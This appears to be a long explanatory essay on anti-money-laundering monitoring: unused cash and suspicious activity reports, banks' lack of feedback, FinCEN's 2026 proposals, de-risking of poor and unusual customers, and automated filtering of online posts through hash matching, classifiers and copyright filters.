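GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted about 167 million such reports filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them, or roughly 9 million, through FinCEN's search portal during that period. Some agencies also use internal systems. When GAO included these systems, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports in 2023 alone.

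Much of the volume results from inflation. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for rising prices. An adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

A report that nobody opens may still have been worth filing, because no one can know in advance which supermarket owner will become a suspect. Agencies told the auditors that they value the reports. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, uses them to find traffickers' bank accounts. Still, each report has a 95% chance of never being opened, which is a good reason to ask whether raising the limit would lose much. The auditors recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed. Firms filed 21.5 million reports in fiscal 2025, a million more than the year before.

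The 5.4% figure is weak evidence about SARs. A bank files a SAR because something about the customer or payment looked wrong, and adds a written explanation, so investigators have more reason to read it than a cash report. When a mandate uses a fixed amount and nobody revises it, inflation extends it to more ordinary transactions, as with the $10,000 threshold for cash reports.

### Why banks hear so little back

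A bank could more easily improve its monitoring if it knew which of its SARs had helped. Congress tried to provide this feedback in a law passed at the start of 2021. The law required the Justice Department to give the Treasury yearly statistics on how often reports led to warrants, arrests and convictions, and required FinCEN to give individual firms feedback as far as practicable.

The Justice Department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the new statistics. GAO found that no agency had supplied them. Twelve agencies had instead described in words how they used the reports. FinCEN had the same problem in an earlier study of the reports' value, because few agencies tracked how they used them.

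Officials gave the auditors several reasons:

- Investigators may read more than 100 reports for one case and find only some of them useful. Case-tracking systems do not record which report led to which piece of evidence.
- The law does not define "use". An agent who reads a report and rules out a suspect has arguably used it, but no arrest follows.
- SARs are confidential. Prosecutors usually leave them out of court papers, so the public record of a trial does not show whether one mattered.

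The officials said tracking every report would cost too much with their existing systems. The Justice Department office that wrote the report did not think it was its job to make other agencies collect better data. Congress had authorised a new office at FinCEN for contact with firms but provided no extra money, and FinCEN had hired nobody for it.

FinCEN does give some feedback. It publishes warnings about new criminal methods, holds meetings with banks and police, and writes to firms whose reports contributed to cases nominated for its awards. A bank can learn what fentanyl traffickers tend to do, but not whether the 3,000 SARs it filed last year were useful.

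The cost objection is reasonable for 4.8 million reports, but much weaker for a sample. FinCEN could pick 5,000 SARs at random each year and ask agencies whether anyone had opened them and what happened next. If 1% of all SARs had helped a case, the sample would contain about 50 such reports, enough for a rough estimate. It would miss reports that become useful years later unless FinCEN checked again. It also would not count criminals who avoided banks for fear of being reported, and this deterrence may be one of the main benefits of monitoring.

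The usefulness of banks' information is easier to measure when police start with a suspect, because each reply from a bank answers an investigator's question. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, an agency can ask FinCEN to find out which firms hold accounts or transactions for someone it reasonably suspects of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive replies, according to FinCEN. But this method finds only people whom the police already suspect, so it cannot replace monitoring for unknown criminals.

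### What banks measure instead

If investigators don't tell a bank which reports helped them, it has to judge its system by what it can count, such as the share of alerts that become SARs. Suppose two of its rules each produce 1,000 alerts a year. A rule on large cash deposits leads to 40 SARs, none of which the police use. A rule on newly opened accounts leads to 30 SARs, ten of which help an investigation. The bank sees only that 4% of the cash alerts and 3% of the new-account alerts became SARs. If it needs to save staff time, it will probably weaken the new-account rule, even though only that rule helped investigators.

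A model trained on the bank's past SARs can make this worse because it will count the 40 useless reports as successes, which is a form of the label problem.

Examiners don't know which SARs helped either, but they can check whether the software covers every product, whether someone tested the thresholds, how many alerts are overdue and whether analysts wrote down their reasons. A bank that wants to do well in an examination therefore spends its money on coverage, clearing alerts and paperwork.

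These checks have some value, because a bank that leaves most payments out of its software will certainly miss crime. TD Bank would have failed nearly all of them. But once a bank has reasonable coverage, examiners cannot use the checks to tell whether its system finds traffickers or only produces well-documented reports on innocent nurses. The bank also has little reason to drop a useless rule, because an examiner would notice that the rule was missing without being able to tell that its reports had been worthless.

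### The April 2026 proposals

The rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would limit most serious enforcement to significant or systemic failures. It would also make effectiveness the standard for assessing anti-money-laundering programmes and give firms credit for using AI that proves useful, without requiring them to adopt it.

Three other federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions made parallel proposals the same month, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), all the proposals would require banks to build FinCEN's national priorities into their risk assessments. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would also give less attention to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" deficiencies.

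The parallel proposals are needed because FinCEN delegates bank examinations to these agencies. If only FinCEN changed its approach, a bank could drop a useless rule with FinCEN's approval, and its regular examiner could still object.

The plan addresses the right problem, but it depends on information that the government mostly lacks. An examiner cannot judge whether a programme gives the police useful reports if the police do not say which reports were useful. Examiners may therefore go back to checking documents, for example to see whether the risk assessment mentions each national priority. Banks would then have different paperwork but little more reason to care about results.

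Another objection is that the rule could excuse too much, and TD Bank's history supports it. In 2012, a manager there rejected a monitoring rule for one type of transfer, and an examiner might well have called the gap isolated. But the bank made many more such decisions, and most of its transaction volume ended up unmonitored. If supervisors act only once a failure is systemic, gaps like these may grow for years before they step in.

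Supporters can reply that the present approach didn't stop TD Bank either. Examiners who spend less time on late forms and missing signatures would have more time to ask why a bank leaves whole categories of payments unmonitored. That reply is persuasive only if the agencies have examiners use the time for those larger questions, which a rule cannot guarantee.

The credit for AI could also turn an optional tool into a detection mandate in practice. Examiners' expectations already helped to make monitoring software compulsory for large US banks. If supervisors start to praise banks that use AI, a compliance officer at a bank without it will have to explain its absence. Regulators could reduce the risk of a mandate by giving credit for better results, whatever method produced them, but they would again need to know the results.

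In October 2026, while all these rules were still proposals, FinCEN imposed a civil penalty on Bank of America, which admitted violating the Bank Secrecy Act. So when banks decide how many reports to file, they know that a bank was recently penalized and that the promised leniency is still only proposed.

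## Why poor and unusual customers lose their accounts

A bank that cannot keep up with its alerts can hire more analysts, adjust its software, or close the accounts that trigger the alerts. Refusing or dropping whole groups of customers instead of managing each customer's risk is called de-risking.

Purely as a business decision, a customer is worth keeping if

yearly revenue > yearly monitoring cost + expected penalty

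Revenue here means what is left after the ordinary costs of running the account. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the bank will miss a crime by this customer in a given year and be fined for it.

Suppose a bank takes in $60 a year from a hospital cleaner in Ohio. She deposits cash from a weekend job and sends money to her parents abroad, so her account triggers an alert every two years. Each alert costs $100 to review, or $50 a year, and the bank expects another $20 a year in penalties, so it loses $10 a year on her account. A surgeon at the same hospital makes the same deposits and transfers, but he also has a mortgage and savings with the bank.

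| Per year | Cleaner | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 | $600 |
| Alert reviews | $50 | $50 |
| Expected penalty | $20 | $20 |
| Profit or loss | −$10 | +$530 |

The bank would still make money on the surgeon with five alerts a year, but it loses money on the cleaner if she triggers more than two in five years. Since most alerts are false, she can lose her account because of reviews that found nothing wrong, even if the bank doesn't think she is dishonest.

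An account is less worthwhile for a bank to keep if the customer brings in little money or makes payments that the bank's software flags as unusual. A bank can't see where cash came from. A recent migrant has no payment history and may send money to countries that the bank treats as high-risk. A charity in a war zone may have to pay its local staff in cash. Where the law also makes banks refund scam victims, that liability adds to the cost of keeping these accounts.

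The calculation also explains why a bank might drop a whole group. Suppose 1,000 customers like the cleaner trigger 500 alerts a year, but 900 of them trigger only 90. If the bank could tell those 900 from the other 100, it would earn $30 a year from each, or $27,000 in total. Telling them apart requires a closer check of all 1,000 customers. If the check costs $40 per customer each year, the total is $40,000, and the bank does better by closing every account. If it costs $20, the total is $20,000, and the bank does better by checking everyone and keeping the 900.

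Cheaper monitoring could therefore help poor customers. If an AI agent cut the cost of reviewing an alert from $100 to $50, the bank would make $15 a year on the cleaner. But this assumes that the number of alerts and the expected penalty stay the same.

### Remittance firms, charities and small foreign banks

In 2020 Congress ordered the US Treasury to study de-risking, and the Treasury published its first strategy in April 2023 after consulting regulators, banks and non-profit organisations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the strategy counts only "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers" as de-risking. A bank that examines one remittance firm carefully and turns it down is not de-risking under this definition. The Treasury identified three groups with the most acute problems:

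- small and medium-sized money services businesses, such as firms that send migrants' wages home
- non-profit organisations that work in high-risk countries
- foreign banks that send few payments through American ones

A remittance firm may have thousands of customers but only one bank account. The bank sees large sums arriving from people it has never met and leaving for countries it considers risky. Suppose the firm pays the bank $12,000 a year, while the extra checks cost $15,000 and the expected penalty is $10,000. The bank saves $13,000 a year by closing the account, and all the firm's customers may have to find another way to send money.

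Many families in Somalia depend on money from relatives abroad, and much of it can pass through a single bank. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest remittance company serving the country, that it would close its account. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order to keep the account open, and they settled in 2014. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of Somali remittance firms. The year before, its federal supervisor had ordered it to improve its controls against money laundering. The timing suggests that pressure from the supervisor contributed to the closures, though a bank with poor controls may also have been unable to serve such firms safely.

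Foreign banks have a similar problem. A correspondent bank holds an account for a foreign bank so that the foreign bank's customers can make payments in, for example, dollars. Much of the cost of checking the foreign bank is the same however many payments it sends. If the checks cost $50,000 a year and the correspondent earns $1 per payment, it makes money on a bank that sends 200,000 payments a year but loses money on a small island's bank that sends 20,000. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in these relationships. These are shares of respondents, not of accounts lost, and they are more than a decade old.

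The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, spoke to charities and banks for *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), a follow-up review of account closures. Charities repeatedly said that banks required every signatory to visit a branch together when one of them changed. Banks had complaints too, including about a charity with more than 100 trustees. Both sides may be behaving reasonably. A bank has to know who controls the money, but checking 100 volunteer trustees can cost more than the account brings in.

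The FCA also heard that banks turn away small businesses that handle a lot of cash because of the expected cost of compliance. Banks often treated pawnbrokers, defence companies and adult entertainment businesses as higher-risk or ineligible. Some banks said they would accept adult entertainment businesses in theory, but in practice they refused them or closed their accounts. A performer who then has to use a personal account may reveal her legal name to clients, which exposes her to blackmail.

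De-risking can also make crime harder to detect. The Treasury warned that it pushes money out of the regulated financial system, as lawyers at Ballard Spahr note in *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2023). If the cleaner loses her account and sends cash with a traveller instead, no bank will monitor the transfer.

### How many accounts banks close

British banks report each year how many customer relationships they ended for financial crime reasons. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) contains the latest figures.

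| Year | Relationships ended |
|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 45,091 |
| 2018/19 | 189,801 |
| 2020/21 | 340,133 |
| 2022/23 | 317,290 |
| 2023/24 | 408,218 |
| 2024/25 | 453,230 |

The number rose tenfold in eight years, including an 11% rise in the last year. About 243 banks supply the data, according to an earlier FCA release. The series is good evidence that banks end more relationships over financial crime, but weak evidence of how many innocent people they drop, because it does not separate customers like the cleaner from criminals or from "money mules", people who let criminals move money through their accounts. More fraud, better detection or more customers would also raise the total.

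In the same returns, a fall in relationships with "politically exposed persons" looks more like de-risking. Banks must make extra checks on these customers, such as senior politicians, because they may be targets for bribery. According to FCA figures for banks and building societies, the number of these relationships fell by 27% between 2019/20 and 2024/25, from 53,897 to 39,308. These customers are often well off, so a bank can decide that even a prosperous customer isn't worth keeping if the checks are expensive enough. Some of the fall may instead reflect people leaving office or banks changing how they classify them.

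The FCA's broadest survey, reported in *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), covered 34 banks and payment firms from July 2022 to June 2023. The middle half of these firms closed between 0.2% and 3.4% of personal accounts, and between 1% and 6.9% of business accounts. Among business customers, firms reported the most refusals, suspensions and closures for digital asset companies, non-profit organisations and trustees.

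Firms most often said they closed accounts because of inactivity or concerns about financial crime. "Financial crime" covered both customers the bank suspected of a crime and customers who had merely failed to produce the right documents. The cost of complying with financial crime rules was the main reason in only a small minority of cases.

That last finding seems to count against the cost explanation, but the data are poor. Some firms counted accounts and others customers, and a few reported closing or refusing more than 100% of them. Firms recorded the reason for many closures as "other". A bank that closes an account because the paperwork is too expensive could also record the reason as a due diligence concern.

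### Separating the causes

For years, according to Just Security, Treasury officials blamed ordinary market forces for any withdrawal of services, while banks blamed the Treasury. The Treasury later concluded that profitability was the main factor in de-risking.

Both explanations can be true at once, because monitoring costs reduce profits. The mandate causes a closure if the bank would have kept the customer had it not been required to monitor her. The bank would have kept the cleaner, who brings in $60 after ordinary costs, so the mandate causes that closure even if the bank records it as "unprofitable". A customer who costs more than she brings in before any monitoring would lose her account even without the mandate.

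Lawyers at two firms criticised the Treasury on roughly these grounds. Davis Polk wrote that it played down the compliance costs and enforcement risks behind decisions about profit. The Consumer Finance Monitor article accused the Treasury of ignoring its own part in the problem, since banks fear examiners will judge them with hindsight. Both firms advise financial companies, which would benefit from lighter rules. But banks made the same point in interviews with the Treasury, saying they found the official guidance unclear and therefore avoided certain types of customer.

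Some of the clearest evidence on the causes comes from the US congressional auditors at GAO, who asked banks why they had closed accounts of money transmitters. The banks gave three kinds of reason:

| Reason | Would it remain without the mandate? |
|---|---|
| The customer did not supply information needed for money laundering checks | Mostly no, though banks would still want some facts about a customer |
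| The cost of those checks made the customer unprofitable | No |
| The customer attracted more attention from regulators | No |

The auditors counted only the last reason as a possible sign of de-risking, but all three appear to result from the law. This evidence is limited because banks have a reason to blame their regulators, and an interview cannot show what a bank would have done under different rules. A stronger study would compare closures at inspected and uninspected banks, as Gara and colleagues did for reports in Italy.

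A bank may also drop a lawful customer to avoid bad publicity, even if the customer triggers no alerts. The FCA reviewed files from a sample of firms and found that banks used the label "reputational risk" inconsistently. Some used it for worries about staff safety, and in other cases the regulator couldn't work out the reason. For example, it did not understand why an old conviction for a non-violent offence should harm a bank's reputation.

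The same review found no case in which a bank closed an account because of the customer's political views. The sample was small and the records were often thin, so this doesn't rule out such cases. American officials have since documented some, but their review focused on political and reputational reasons and offers little evidence about cases like the cleaner's.

### Bias and business decisions

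The FCA confirms that UK rules let banks refuse customers who cost too much to serve, unless they apply for a basic account. But that cost can come from a biased system.

Suppose two customers behave the same way. Each brings in $60 a year, carries an expected penalty of $20 a year and makes payments that trigger one alert every ten years. One of them has a name similar to one on a sanctions list, which adds four alerts from false matches over the same period. At $100 per alert, his alerts cost $50 a year and the other customer's cost $10. The bank loses $10 a year on him and earns $30 on the other. If it closes every unprofitable account, he loses his because of his name, even though nobody at the bank considered his origin.

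A bank could investigate why poor and unusual customers lose their accounts by making two comparisons. It could first check whether customers who behave alike trigger different numbers of alerts depending on their name or origin, which would mean the detection system is biased. It could then check whether customers with the same revenue and the same alerts have different chances of losing their accounts, which would mean the decision to close is biased. If neither comparison shows a difference, the closures probably reflect costs, though they may still be harsh for poor customers.

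British equality law draws the line somewhat differently. It covers direct discrimination, such as refusing someone because of race or religion, and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A bank that closes accounts solely on cost could still break the law if its software inflated the cost for one ethnic group. Poverty is not a protected characteristic, so a small balance alone would not give the cleaner such a claim.

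Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA that banks were more likely to reject applicants with a "Muslim-sounding" name. The FCA reported this as a concern but gave no rejection rates. It said banks that screen applications automatically should monitor their systems for worse outcomes among particular groups. To do this, a bank needs to know its customers' ethnicity or religion, or estimate it from their names, and many banks would hesitate to collect such data. Outsiders could instead send pairs of applications that differ only in the name, although this would test only refusals of new customers.

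Model bias can also grow over time. A model that has learned analysts' old suspicions raises more alerts on the same kinds of customer. Those alerts can add new suspicions to the records, and they make those customers less profitable. Once the bank closes their accounts, it no longer sees what they do, so it will not discover its mistake.

### Closures without an explanation

Customers could correct some mistakes if the bank explained them. A cleaner, for instance, could show payslips from her weekend job. But banks are not allowed to tell customers about a suspicious activity report, so a bank that closes an account after filing one usually cannot give the full reason.

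This secrecy also affects customers whom the bank has never reported. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, customers who got no explanation could infer that they had been reported. A cautious bank therefore has a reason to send everyone the same vague letter, which also hides when it closed an account to cut costs, to protect its reputation or by mistake.

The UK has tried to improve matters for new customers. Regulations quoted by DLA Piper (2025) require payment firms to give at least 90 days' notice when they end open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. The notice must give reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision. Similar requirements cover basic accounts, and banks must also explain why they refuse an application for one, according to A&O Shearman's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts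 (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*.

The rules should help a shopkeeper whose bank finds cash businesses too expensive to serve, because the bank can give that reason without revealing a report of suspicious activity. They help a customer like the nurse less if her bank has reported her transfer, because a detailed explanation could reveal the bank's suspicion. Customers with older contracts do not benefit until they sign new ones.

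British customers who think a closure was unfair can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can examine the decision and order the bank to reopen the account or pay compensation. This process is of limited use to someone who needs an account next week to receive wages.

### The right to a basic account

If customers have a right to an account, banks can't refuse them for being unprofitable. In the UK, the nine largest retail banking groups must offer a free basic account, without an overdraft, to eligible people who cannot get another one. They may refuse only for a few reasons, mainly legal ones, which do not include reputation or low profit. The FCA reports that customers had about 7.4 million of these accounts in June 2023. If the cleaner lived in Britain and qualified, one of these banks would have to accept the $10 loss on the account.

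A 2014 EU directive gives consumers legally resident in the EU a similar right, so the nurse in Dublin has it too. The FCA says France offers residents a right to an account and a quick appeal against closure. Belgium extends the right to businesses. Britain has no such right for businesses or charities, which leaves out many of the customers de-risking affects most.

Even for individuals, the right to a basic account is limited, because banks may refuse one over financial crime concerns. The same software that makes a customer expensive to serve can also give banks this reason to refuse. In the 2023 survey, refusal rates in the middle half of firms ranged from 1% to 35.7%. The FCA later found that much of the difference came from how firms counted. Some ran their crime checks before customers formally applied for a basic account and did not count the people they rejected at that stage, so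 a firm with a low reported rate may still have refused many people.

Some people also never learn that the accounts exist. Banks often failed to mention them clearly on their websites, and staff at homelessness charities struggled to get information. In May 2022 about 1.1 million British adults had no payment account, although some of them didn't want one.

International guidance is meant to reduce the cost of serving such customers rather than force banks to bear it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) changed its standards in February 2025 to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, and published new guidance on financial inclusion that June. If one alert every four years were enough to monitor the cleaner adequately, the bank's review cost would fall to $25 a year and it would make $15 on her account.

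However, the guidance leaves the decision to the bank, which still has to satisfy its examiners. In the United States, for example, FinCEN tells banks that they are "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving money services businesses if they can manage the risk. But compliance officers know that if they accept a remittance firm, an examiner may later find the controls inadequate, and they have had little to fear from turning such firms away.

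### The US order on fair access to banking

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he calls "politicized or unlawful debanking". As DLA Piper's *"Fair banking" Executive Order targets politicized debanking and reputational risk* (2025) explains, it opposes denying services because of someone's political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. It also told bank regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance. Since then, regulators have acted in several steps:

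- In September 2025 the OCC announced that such closures could count against a bank when it applies to open a branch or merge. They could also lower its score for serving local communities, according to Woods Rogers' *"Fair Banking" Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025).
- In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, finalised a rule that stops them from criticising a bank over reputation risk. The OCC (2026) adds that they may no longer encourage a bank to close accounts because of customers' political or religious views.
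- In October 2026 the OCC published its review of the nine largest national banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, then moved against debanking as well, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

For the October review, officials examined nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of bank documents. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes cases on both sides of American politics. PNC refused credit to a media company after staff objected to its conservative owners, and Capital One declined to serve organisations that supported abortion rights. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) reports that all nine banks had policies that may have restricted access in this way, and that some limited services to whole industries, including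 coal, firearms and digital assets.

These documents are better evidence of motive than a bank's own explanation years later. But the OCC could not establish how common such closures were, and some of its examples did not prove that banks had refused customers for political reasons. TD Bank, for instance, had doubts about an anti-immigration group that wanted a pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it didn't qualify. Fighting debanking is a political priority for the president, who is suing JPMorgan over the closure of his own accounts. In *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026), experts told Compliance Week that they saw political motives behind the review.

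The order mainly addresses decisions based on beliefs, reputation or disfavoured industries, whereas a bank may close the cleaner's account because she triggers too many alerts. A remittance firm could argue that it lost its account over a lawful business activity, but the bank could answer that the firm was too expensive to monitor. According to Brown, the OCC accepts that money laundering rules can justify refusing a customer and warns that banks may use them as a "pretext". Such a pretext is hard to disprove because a bank can nearly always point to real monitoring costs.

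Penalties for unfair closures give banks a reason to keep some customers they would otherwise drop. If closing the cleaner's account carried an expected penalty of $15, the bank would keep it and lose $10 a year. A bank that can be punished both for missing a criminal and for dropping an innocent person has more reason to judge each customer properly, although this also raises its costs.

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to let banks shift resources away from low-risk customers would do more for the cleaner, because it could reduce the alerts that make her unprofitable. The main condition, which Davis Polk identified when it reviewed a similar idea in the Treasury's 2023 strategy, is that supervisors accept less work on lower priorities. If they expect banks to do more in one area without doing less in another, customers like her will cost more to keep.

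## Automatic filtering of posts and messages

When a bank's software flags the nurse's transfer, an analyst usually looks at it before anything happens to her. A platform often blocks or deletes a post as soon as its software flags it, so a false positive suppresses lawful speech. If the platform also reports the post as child abuse material, the user may lose her account and face a police investigation. Platforms have much the same reason as banks to flag too much, since regulators rarely punish them for deleting lawful posts.

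How often a filter makes such mistakes depends on the technology and the kind of content. The two main technologies are hash matching and classifiers.

### How hash matching works

As Ofcom describes it, hash matching compares the digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload with a list of hashes of harmful images. The list contains no pictures, so a platform can search for an abuse image without keeping a copy.

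Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) distinguishes two methods. Cryptographic hash matching finds only exact copies. If someone changes a single pixel, the file gets a completely different hash and escapes. Perceptual hash matching also finds altered copies, because similar pictures get similar hashes. A simple version works like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
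2. In each row it compares every square with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows produce a hash of 64 digits.
3. It counts how many digits differ between this hash and each hash on the list.
4. It flags the picture if no more than, say, eight digits differ.

A compressed copy of a listed image might differ in three digits, while an unrelated picture will differ in about 32. If the platform raises the limit for a match from eight differing digits to twelve, it will catch more cropped or edited copies but also flag more unrelated pictures.

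A longer list also produces more false matches. If the digits of unrelated pictures' hashes were random, two hashes would differ in eight or fewer digits about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. But a platform with a million hashes on its list makes a million comparisons for each upload, so about one innocent upload in 3,600 would match a hash on the list. Real systems use longer hashes to prevent this. PDQ, a method that Facebook released for anyone to use, produces hashes with 256 digits.

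The software checks only whether a picture is nearly the same as one on the list, so even a perfect match can be a mistake if whoever added the listed picture misjudged it.

### How classifiers work and why they make more mistakes

Hash matching can't find new images, so to detect them a platform needs a classifier, a model that can score content outside its training data. Developers train it on labelled examples, as banks do with past transactions, but it learns from shapes, colours or words instead of amounts and countries. The platform then flags every upload that scores above a threshold.

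The two methods make different errors because they do different jobs. Few innocent pictures look almost exactly like a listed abuse image, but many share features with abuse images in general, such as a child's bare skin. Suppose users upload 10 million pictures, of which 100 show child abuse, and 60 of those are already on the list. The figures below are invented:

| | Hash matching | Classifier |
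|---|---|---|
| Abuse images caught | 57 | 80 |
| Abuse images missed | 43 | 20 |
| Lawful pictures flagged | 1 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 98% | 7% |
| Recall | 57% | 80% |

The classifier wrongly flags only one lawful picture in 10,000, so its precision is low mainly because illegal pictures are rare. If the platform deleted every flagged picture, using the classifier instead of hash matching would remove 23 more illegal pictures and 999 more lawful ones.

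Those 23 may matter more than the others, because a new image can be the first sign that someone is abusing a child now, whereas police may have identified the child in a well-known image years ago. This is the best argument for classifiers, and it is why comparing precision alone understates their value.

A false positive can do serious harm, however. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a swollen penis. At a nurse's request, the family took photographs for a doctor. The father's phone copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google closed his account, which held his email, contacts and family photographs, and reported him. The police obtained his data, investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

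The classifier had correctly detected a naked child. It had no access to the reason for the picture.

### Why copyright and terrorism depend on context

Child abuse images are illegal in nearly every setting, so a post that accurately matches a known image is usually illegal. With other content, the same file can be lawful in one post and illegal in another. A film clip may be piracy on one channel and a lawful quotation in a critic's review. A terrorist group's execution video is propaganda when a supporter posts it, but may be evidence when a human rights group posts it.

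A hash matches in all these cases because the clip is the same. A classifier can take in more of the post, such as a caption, but whether the post is illegal often depends on facts outside it. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, argues that for many offences, such off-platform information can determine guilt or innocence, and that decisions made without it become arbitrary. The criticism is strongest for offences that depend on intention or consent.

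The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content excludes material that people publish for education, journalism, art or research, but platforms have to apply that exclusion to an enormous number of posts. In 2017, after YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, it removed many that documented the war in Syria. It restored some after the people who had collected them complained, but other videos may stay deleted because the witnesses who posted them have since died or fled.

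### Copyright filters under EU law

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable when their users upload protected works without permission. A platform without a licence can avoid liability only if it has made "best efforts" to obtain one, to keep out works that rights holders have identified, and to remove infringing copies quickly after a notice and stop them from returning.

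Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive doesn't mention filters. It bars platforms from blocking lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche, and imposes no general duty to monitor. It also requires a complaints system with human review, and sets lighter duties for young companies with a small turnover.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the duty in Article 17 to keep works out, arguing that it forced platforms to filter and so violated freedom of expression. In its judgment of April 2022, in case C-401/19, the Court agreed that the duty forced platforms to filter, but not that it violated freedom of expression. Platforms would have to check uploads before publication and, depending on the number of uploads, could do so only with automatic recognition tools. Neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative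 at the hearing, so in practice Article 17 requires automatic detection.

The Court nevertheless upheld the article because of its safeguards, and interpreted them strictly. A filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also can't be required to block content if they would have to make their own legal assessment of whether it is unlawful. Rights holders must first give platforms the necessary information.

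Suppose the nurse uploads a complete film that its producer has identified. A filter can block it, because hardly any exception would cover the whole film. If she uploads a ten-minute review containing 40 seconds of the film, the match is just as accurate, but someone has to judge whether the clip is a lawful quotation. On the Court's reasoning, the platform should not block the review based on the match alone.

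Germany turned this principle into numeric limits that software can apply. Its law presumes that certain short extracts are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text, or a picture file of up to 125 kilobytes. To qualify, the upload must use less than half of the work, combine it with other material, and earn the user little or nothing. The platform then leaves the post online while it deals with any complaint. For longer extracts, users can mark the upload as legally permitted.

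These limits protect many harmless posts, but they don't match the law of quotation, since a 12-second clip can infringe copyright and a 40-second one can be lawful. The German rule mainly determines who has to wait while a person examines the case, which for short clips is the rights holder.

#### What YouTube's disputes show

YouTube's filter, Content ID, has operated since 2007, long before Article 17. Rights holders supply reference copies of songs and videos, and the software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it automatically blocks the video, tracks its viewing figures, or gives its advertising income to the rights holder, depending on which option the rights holder chose. Rights holders choose to take the income in more than 90% of claims, so most claims leave the video up, but the creator still loses that income when a claim is wrong.

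According to YouTube's first copyright transparency report, Content ID produced about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of the disputes, which reversed about 2.2 million claims. By 2024, Content ID was producing about 2.2 billion claims a year, and uploaders still disputed fewer than 1%.

Neither the low dispute rate nor the share of disputes that uploaders win measures the system's error rate, although rights holders can cite the first as evidence of accuracy and critics can cite the second as evidence against it. If every undisputed claim was correct, only 0.3% of the 722 million claims were wrong. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, about 434 million were wrong. The second assumption is clearly unrealistic, because people with a good case are more likely to dispute a claim, but the first is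 also hard to believe.

An undisputed claim is not necessarily correct. The uploader may have agreed with it, but she may not have known that the law allows quotation, or she may have had only 30 views and no income to protect. The rights holder decides the first dispute itself. If she continues to dispute the claim, it can send a formal takedown notice, which may put her channel at risk. A careful uploader could accept a wrong claim to avoid that risk.

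The reversed claims are also an imperfect measure of error. If a rights holder does not answer a dispute within 30 days, the claim expires and the uploader wins, even if the claim was right.

A random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate. Independent lawyers could examine 2,000 claims, disputed or not. If they found 40 wrong ones, the error rate would be about 2%. Across 722 million claims, that would be more than 14 million mistakes, over six times as many as were found through disputes.

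#### A test of looser filtering

Over-removal, the deletion of lawful or permitted posts, became easier to see in 2020. When the pandemic kept YouTube's moderators at home, the company let its software remove more videos without human review. It accepted more mistaken removals to keep harmful videos offline.

| YouTube, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
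| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals almost doubled, while the number of restored videos roughly quadrupled. This is good evidence that the extra removals included a larger share of mistakes, though YouTube also assigned more staff to appeals and users may have uploaded different material during the lockdowns. The removals in the table enforced YouTube's own rules rather than a legal duty. A platform under a detection mandate would face the same choice, but could also be fined for the harmful videos it left online.

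### The UK's recommended filters

British law uses recommendations instead of a general liability like Article 17's. On 18 May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching against intimate images that people share without the subject's consent. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) gives the reasons: the abuse is widespread and probably growing, generative AI makes it easier to commit, and some platforms already use the method effectively.

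The measure covers only content that users share publicly. It applies to large services with a medium or high risk of such abuse. It also applies to three other kinds of high-risk service: pornography sites, file-sharing services, and any service with more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK.

#### Why a recommendation binds

The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to tackle illegal content, and Ofcom's codes describe ways to do it. A platform that follows the relevant recommendations counts as complying, while one that uses another method has to keep a record of it and be ready to defend it.

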